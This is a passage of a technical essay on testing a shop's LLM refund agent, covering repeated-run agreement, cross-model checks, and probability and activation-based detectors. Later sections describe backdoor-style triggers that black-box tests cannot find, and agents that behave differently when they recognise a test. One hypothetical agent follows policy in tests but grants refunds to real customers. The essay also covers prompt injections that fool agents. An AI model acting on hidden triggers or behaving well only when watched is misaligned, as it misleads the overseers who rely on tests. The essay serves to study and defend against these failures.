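GPQA questions have only four options, so some agreement on a wrong answer is bound to occur by chance. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to work out how much. When GPT-4.1's most common answer to a question was wrong, it received about 87% of the votes on average. They also simulated a model with the same accuracy on each question whose wrong answers were spread evenly across the three incorrect options. When that model's most common answer was wrong, it received only about 38% of the votes.

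A second simulation made some wrong answers more likely than others on each question, based on other runs of the same question, and drew every vote independently. This raised the figure to about 79%. Across all the GPT-4.1 models and prompts, chance alone reproduced 34–55% of the agreement on wrong answers, while the second simulation reproduced 81–93% on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME.

The preferences reproduced nearly all of it on both benchmarks for five open-weight models, which Zhang and colleagues sampled with a single fixed prompt. The remaining gap for GPT-4.1 on AIME may exist because Ding's participants each wrote their own prompts. A simulation that let preferences vary between runs more than closed that gap. The two datasets differ in both models and sampling method, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

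Independent runs therefore don't protect the shop. They all draw from the same output distribution, so if the wrong refund is the most likely output, they will agree on it without influencing one another.

Letting a model reason before it answers seems to strengthen such preferences. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 answers to mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions from open-weight models. The cleanest comparison used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can run with reasoning on or off with the same weights. Althoubi measured pairwise agreement among the wrong answers only.

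Switching reasoning on raised this measure in all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks), by a median of 0.13. For Qwen3-8B on GPQA, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77. Part of the increase could be because a reasoning model gets only the harder questions wrong. But the measure also rose on questions where both modes made at least two errors, in all nine comparisons that had enough of these questions.

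But reasoning also prevents many errors. On average, it cut the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right from 37% to 14%. Agreement remained a good warning sign, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.94 with reasoning on and 0.87 to 0.96 with it off. A shop would usually be better off with reasoning on, though a larger share of the remaining errors would probably repeat.

The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant may also contribute to repeated errors. Huang and colleagues compared five models before and after this training on 22,267 factual questions. Wrong answers with a probability of at least 0.95 became 10 to 35 times as common. For Qwen3-8B, they rose from 50 to 1,768.

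The cause can also lie outside the model. If someone uploads an outdated returns policy to the shop's database, every run reads it and makes the same mistake. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found this effect even across models from three vendors, each answering from the same five retrieved documents. Their agreement averaged 0.94 when the documents were clean and fell to 0.84 when most of the documents supported a false answer, presumably because the models weighed the conflicting evidence differently. When all five supported the false answer, agreement rose to 0.96, and the answer was wrong for 99 of 100 questions. In this case, agreement between the models mostly reflected whether the documents agreed with each other.

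### Varying the wording

If a detail of the wording triggers the error, changing the wording may expose it. The shop could test this without looking inside the agent, by paraphrasing the customer's message, translating it or adding an irrelevant sentence, and checking whether the agent still does the same thing.

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They changed each question in up to ten ways, with three variants of each, and measured how consistent the answers were. Of the 2,014 errors, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, so a filter with that threshold would have passed them. In 78% of these consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer in every variant.

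The filter would have flagged about 10% of all cases, and those contained 40% of the errors. The error rate among the cases it passed was 5.8%, down from 8.7% overall. That still makes the filter reasonably useful to a review team with limited time, but it isn't enough to certify the remaining answers.

Paraphrasing a question doesn't seem to change a consistently wrong answer much more often than asking again does. Among the errors that passed the filter, the wrong answer was the same every time in 69% of cases when the question was paraphrased, and in 70% when Zhang and colleagues repeated it with different instructions for reasoning. Similarly, on 28% of GPQA questions in Ding's data, GPT-4.1 gave highly consistent wrong answers to every participant who asked, despite their different prompts.

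Reordering the answer options can reveal position effects that repeated runs in a single order cannot. Ding reshuffled the four options on 48 GPQA questions and drew 50 answers for each order. GPT-4.1 mini kept the same answer across all the orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 did so on 56%. Part of their agreement in the original order had therefore come from the position of an option.

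The shuffling also lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, though with so few questions the size of the drop is uncertain. A gate that varies the input will therefore also stop some correct actions. Reworded prompts gave a very strong signal in Sethi's experiment, so the value of varying the input depends on the task. The shop should measure it on its own messages before relying on it.

### Comparing different models

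A model from another vendor may not make the error that the agent repeats. If the two models erred independently, each on 10% of messages, both would be wrong on 1%, and a rule that accepts only matching answers would reject at least 90% of the agent's errors.

Different models often get the same items wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova calculated that independent errors would coincide on about 45 of the 4,264 test items that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had in common. Both models were wrong on 282 items, and on 159 of those both were also highly consistent. The paper's figure of 3.5 times the expected number compares the 159 with the 45. If the two models had similar error rates, each was wrong on about 10% of items, and when one was wrong, the other was also wrong roughly two thirds of the time.

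Some of this overlap arises because certain questions are hard for every model, but models that miss the same question can still give different wrong answers. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions to see how often their wrong answers matched. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same option 50–71% of the time. Each model's general preference for certain answer letters would by itself produce a match only 27–38% of the time. Each pair had only 12 to 15 such questions, and the excess for Claude Opus 4.7 could be due to chance.

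A second model would still expose about a third of the errors on the finance questions, and possibly more, which makes it about as useful there as varying the wording. But it can do harm even when nothing is wrong. In Mohanty and colleagues' system, the software discarded the document it trusted least when the models disagreed. With clean documents, the models sometimes phrased the same fact differently, and the software discarded good evidence on 11 of 100 questions. Using models from different vendors also wouldn't protect the shop from the outdated returns policy if every model reads it.

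### Scoring actions with a second model's probabilities

The agent's own token probabilities would be a more direct sign of uncertainty, but the shop can't see them. Zhao and colleagues use a second model's probabilities instead. A fairly small open-weight model, such as Qwen3-32B, is given the same conversation and tool descriptions as the agent, along with the agent's proposed call. The software then looks up the probability the second model assigns to each part of that call, so the second model doesn't have to write a call of its own.

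The simplest score is the average log probability of the argument values, such as the order number and the amount. It favours values that are common everywhere, so a second version subtracts what the model would expect without the request:

score = log P(values | full context) − log P(values | context without the request).

If a customer asks for a $40 refund, including the request in the model's input makes "40" much more probable, but not "400". A third option is to ask the second model whether the call is correct and measure the probability it gives to "yes".

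On the two near-deterministic models, scores based on argument values reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77. The version that subtracts the expected value beat agreement by 0.19 on one model and 0.14 on the other, but it did not clearly beat agreement on the more variable models. Scoring a call took about 0.16 seconds with a 14-billion-parameter model, so for a near-deterministic agent, scoring uses less compute than five runs and works better.

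Agreement between runs is a modest filter for errors. In one test on tool calls, accepting only the better-scored half raised accuracy from 37% to 52%, which is far too low for an agent to issue refunds unsupervised.

The score can also rank errors above correct calls. When the correct call needs an unusual value, the second model may assign a higher probability to a common but wrong one. The shop would need checked examples of each kind of task to learn whether a higher score indicates a correct call or an error. The yes/no question did no better than chance (0.52) when the request left out a required argument. Zhao and colleagues make no claim about errors that depend on facts missing from the context. If the returns policy were outdated, for example, the second model would read the same policy and probably approve the refund.

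In two other experiments, the agent saw the score after each step. On a set of command-line tasks, its success rate rose from 40% to 52%, compared with 44% when random numbers replaced the score. On tasks in simulated apps, the rate rose from 60% to 73%, but random numbers raised it just as much. Failed steps in the apps usually produced an error message, so the agent already had the information it needed, and seeing any number seemed to make it more careful.

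### Why a reference works better for near-deterministic agents

When an agent hardly varies between runs, its self-agreement provides almost no information. However, it is easy to detect a change by comparing the agent's current runs with its past ones, because there is little ordinary variation to obscure it.

Suppose all 20 stored runs on the kettle message ended in a refund, and three new runs all end in an escalation. If nothing had changed, the three escalations would be equally likely to fall on any three of the 23 runs. There are 1,771 ways to choose three runs, so the p-value is 1/1,771, or about 0.0006. Suppose instead that the agent refunds in 60% of runs and escalates in 40%, and an update reverses those shares. To detect this four times out of five, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the shop would need about 40 new runs even if it knew the old shares exactly.

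Harmless changes stand out just as clearly. If an update makes the agent write "40.00" instead of "40", every run will differ from the reference, and the alarm will go off unless the grouping step treats the two as equal. But a small shift in the agent's probabilities may go unnoticed until it changes the most likely action, which is another reason to store some messages on which the runs already disagree.

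Someone still has to check the reference for errors that were there from the start, but this takes much less work for a near-deterministic agent. The runs on each message are nearly all the same, so reading one run for each of the fifty stored messages effectively checks almost the whole file.

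## Rare and triggered behaviour, and what deeper access adds

Even a fully checked reference covers only fifty messages. Suppose the agent sends one refund in 1,000 to the wrong customer. The error could be random, with a 0.1% chance in every run whatever the message. Or one message in 1,000, perhaps any that mentions two order numbers, could trigger it in every run, while the rest never do.

Both faults occur at the same overall rate, but the same tests don't find both. The table shows the chance of seeing each fault at least once.

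| How the shop spends 1,000 runs | Random fault | Triggered fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random messages, one run each | 63% | 63% |
| 50 random messages, 20 runs each | 63% | 4.9% |
| One random message, 1,000 runs | 63% | 0.1% |

Repeating a message helps find only the random fault. If a message has one order number, no number of runs will show what the agent does with two. Spreading the runs over more messages is better for finding triggered faults, but one run per message gives no agreement score. The missing score matters little here, because the agent makes the same mistake every time on a triggering message and would score 1.0. With or without the score, someone has to notice that the money went to the wrong person.

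Repeated runs become useful again once a fault turns up. If the shop reruns the message 20 times and the fault keeps coming back, something in the message probably triggers it. The overall fault rate can't show whether there is a trigger. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic with a model*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models reached the live systems of real organisations. That is one run in 47,000, which could mean a tiny risk in every run or a large risk in a few test set-ups.

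### How many different inputs a test needs

If one message in 1,000 is a trigger, the probability that 500 random test messages include no triggers is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61. The shop needs about ln(20)/0.001, or roughly 3,000 messages, for a 95% chance of including at least one trigger, and about 4,600 for a 99% chance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

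A coverage guarantee doesn't help, because it applies to the average over messages. If the gate's coverage would otherwise be 95%, failing on every triggering message lowers it by about 0.1 percentage points, so a 90% guarantee still holds. A shop that receives 100,000 messages a year would make about 100 of these errors.

### The limits of black-box testing

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies agents whose triggers are rare in tests but common in use, such as a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow but is used in a snowy region. Suppose the shop's agent gets every message that mentions a product recall wrong and everything else right. Such messages make up one in 1,000 test messages, but one in five customer messages after a recall.

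The proof compares this agent with a safe one that behaves identically on all other messages. If no test message mentions a recall, the results look the same for both agents, and the shop has to give both the same estimated error rate. Their true error rates are 0% and 20%, so the estimate is off by at least 10 points on average. For m random test messages, Srivastava proves that the expected error, for at least one of the two agents, is no less than

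(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

Here ε is the share of triggers among test messages, δ is their share in use, and L is the difference in average loss between triggering and other messages, which is 1 in this example. The published bound is 3.0 percentage points with 500 test messages and 0.25 points with 3,000. For 500 messages, the argument above gives 6.1 points, about twice the published bound, so that bound is valid but loose. The theorem therefore matters only when there are too few test messages to be likely to include a trigger.

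To stop a tester from gaining an advantage by choosing each message based on earlier replies, Srivastava scatters the triggers over all possible messages using a hash function, which assigns each message a number that looks random. No reply then gives a hint about where the triggers are, and m queries find one with probability at most mε. The expected error is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε).

With 500 queries, the bound is only about 0.01 percentage points. It is small because scattered triggers are as rare in use as in tests, so a tester who assumed there were none would be off by only about 0.1 points. The theorem shows that clever questioning can't speed up the search for triggers without a pattern, but it doesn't show that these triggers pose a large risk.

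Srivastava makes the risk large by using a secret key. Each input contains a code, and the agent misbehaves only if the code matches the rest of the input under a trapdoor one-way function. Finding a matching code is easy with the key and infeasible without it. Whoever runs the deployment holds the key, so every input there can be a trigger. A tester without the key can only guess, and with 128-bit codes each guess succeeds with probability about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. No efficient tester can then tell this agent from a safe one with more than a negligible advantage over chance. The result depends on the standard but unproven assumption that such functions exist, and on the tester being unable to compute the function.

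These are worst cases because the agent has to match a safe one exactly on every message that isn't a trigger, and in the last construction someone has to build the secret check on purpose. Srivastava says the bounds don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. An ordinary agent that mishandles recalls would probably also make some mistakes on related messages, such as questions about safety notices, and a tester who knows the business could deliberately write recall messages. Srivastava extends the results to triggers that only partly change the output, but still assumes no difference on other messages. How many tests an ordinary agent needs is therefore an open question.

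The theorems also assume that the tester has no live messages, but the shop has them. After the recall, a random sample of 14 customer messages would have a 95% chance of including at least one about it.

### When the agent recognises a test

Signs of a test can also trigger different behaviour. Suppose the agent escalates refund requests for clearance kettles, as the policy requires, when a message looks like a test, but grants them to real customers. The stored reference runs and next month's replays all end in escalation, so they agree perfectly but don't represent what customers get. More replays wouldn't reveal the difference, and the comparison wouldn't detect an update that changed the agent's behaviour only in real conversations.

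Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify each transcript as one or the other. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

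A shop's stored messages may be harder to recognise as a test, because many of the tests in this collection were short benchmark questions. Li and colleagues also measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to test recognition changed safety-relevant behaviour. OpenAI states on its alignment site that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Kaplan found no sign of such an effect in a study of models trained on harmful advice, but doesn't rule one out. Two judge models rated the test questions in that study 6 out of 7 for how test-like they looked, but behaviour shifted no more on the most test-like questions than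 on the others.

The shop can check whether the agent behaves differently in testing by replaying real messages on its test system soon after they arrive and comparing each replay with what the agent did for the customer. If the setting makes no difference, the live run and the replay are exchangeable, and disagreements should be equally likely to go in either direction. Suppose 14 of 200 pairs differ, and in 12 of those the agent refunded the customer in the live run but escalated in the replay. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 1.3% of the time. An outdated database in the test system could also cause the split, and would make the reference just as unrepresentative.

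### Token probabilities

Token probabilities reduce the number of runs a tester needs. When a run ends in one of a few known answers, a tester with black-box access records a single answer. A tester with token probabilities sees how likely each answer was at that point, for example 26%, 43%, 21% and 10% for four options. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, use these numbers in a stopping rule based on bets, like Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's. To test whether one answer is more likely than another, they multiply the wealth after each run by

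1 + λ(a − b),

where a and b are the two answers' probabilities in that run and λ is the share of the wealth they stake.

Suppose that in every run, at the moment of decision, the agent has a 55% probability of issuing a refund and a 45% probability of escalating. With nearly everything staked, the wealth grows by a factor of about 1.1 per run and reaches 20 after about 32 runs. A test that counts only the final actions would need about 600 runs. But if the agent's reasoning has already determined the action in each run, the probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and provide no information beyond the action itself.

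In experiments on 90 multiple-choice questions, the method needed 46.4% to 95.6% fewer runs than one that counts answers. Huang and colleagues tested only one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and artificially flattened its answer probabilities to create close contests between answers. The average number of runs fell from 46 to 25 with the least flattening and from 1,733 to 77 with the most.

The advantage was much smaller with the model's natural probabilities and a limit of 128 runs. The method identified the most probable answer in 91% of trials, compared with 89% for counting answers. It helped more with Llama-3.2-1B, where the figures were 57% and at most 38%. The most probable answer can still be wrong, and in the flattened experiments accuracy was 71–73% regardless of method. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it wouldn't work directly on free text or on tool calls with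 many possible arguments.

Token probabilities could also reveal a random fault before it happens. If a single token determines which customer the agent picks, a 0.1% chance of picking the wrong one might be visible in one run instead of 3,000, provided the service reports such small probabilities. This does not work for a triggered fault, because the wrong customer may have almost no probability until a triggering message arrives.

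### Internal activations

Activations can show a change that does not appear in the outputs. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with the same model trained on correct advice. The questions tested whether the model would seek more resources or influence than its task required. After the harmful training, the share of acceptable answers was 1.2 percentage points lower with step-by-step reasoning on, which is within the noise, and 30 points lower with it off. An internal measure of power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value in a model trained only on harmful advice.

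Kaplan took the internal measurements with reasoning off, though, so a black-box tester who could switch off reasoning would have found the same problem. The measure also reacted to harmless changes. Training on correct advice moved it about twice as far as the harmful content then moved it, without making the model's answers less acceptable. An operator who saw only the activations could tell that the model had changed, but not whether the change was bad.

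Activations can also help show whether a model recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use activations to separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. An auditor could use such a classifier to see whether a model treats stored messages as tests, but would still need to compare the model's actions to know whether this affects its behaviour.

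The closest evidence on catching a bad action as it happens comes from Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram's *The Agent Knew* (2026). They gave four open-weight agents tasks in which one fact, such as a line in a policy, decided whether an action was authorised. Their detector computes a weighted sum of the agent's activations after the agent has reasoned but before it writes the tool call. In new scenarios, the detector flagged 84–98% of unauthorised actions and 7–14% of authorised ones.

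Fayyazi and colleagues then tested the detector on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 10% of harmless calls, it flagged only 7% of one model's injected calls and 9% of another's, no better than chance. The researchers explain that the detector responds to the agent's own assessment that an action is unauthorised, and these agents had mistaken the planted instructions for the user's.

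Refitting the detector on 29 AgentDojo tasks raised the share of injected calls it caught to 88–89%. It also worked on attackers' goals left out of the fitting, with an AUROC of 0.93 for gpt-oss and 0.995 for Gemma-4. Unlike agreement between runs, this detector needs only one run and can catch an action that the agent would repeat every time. But it needs examples of the kind of failure it is supposed to catch, which won't be available for a trigger that nobody has thought of.

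Reading the agent's written reasoning can work as well as scoring its activations. On the authorisation tasks, a language model that read the reasoning just before each action had an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.941 for the activations. The language model took about 33 seconds per call, while scoring the activations took less than a tenth of a second. For a shop that can see its agent's reasoning, using activations would mainly save time and computation.

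Srivastava also proves that a tester with internal access can estimate the risk in use, as long as the detector's sensitivity (the share of triggers it flags) plus its specificity (the share of other cases it doesn't flag) is greater than 1. With 88% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the sum is 1.78, and about 65,000 live messages and as many test messages are enough to estimate the risk to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. For the detector trained elsewhere, the sum is at most 0.99, so the theorem doesn't apply. If the shop has a random sample of live messages, it can have people check about 740 outcomes and estimate its error rate just as precisely without internal access.
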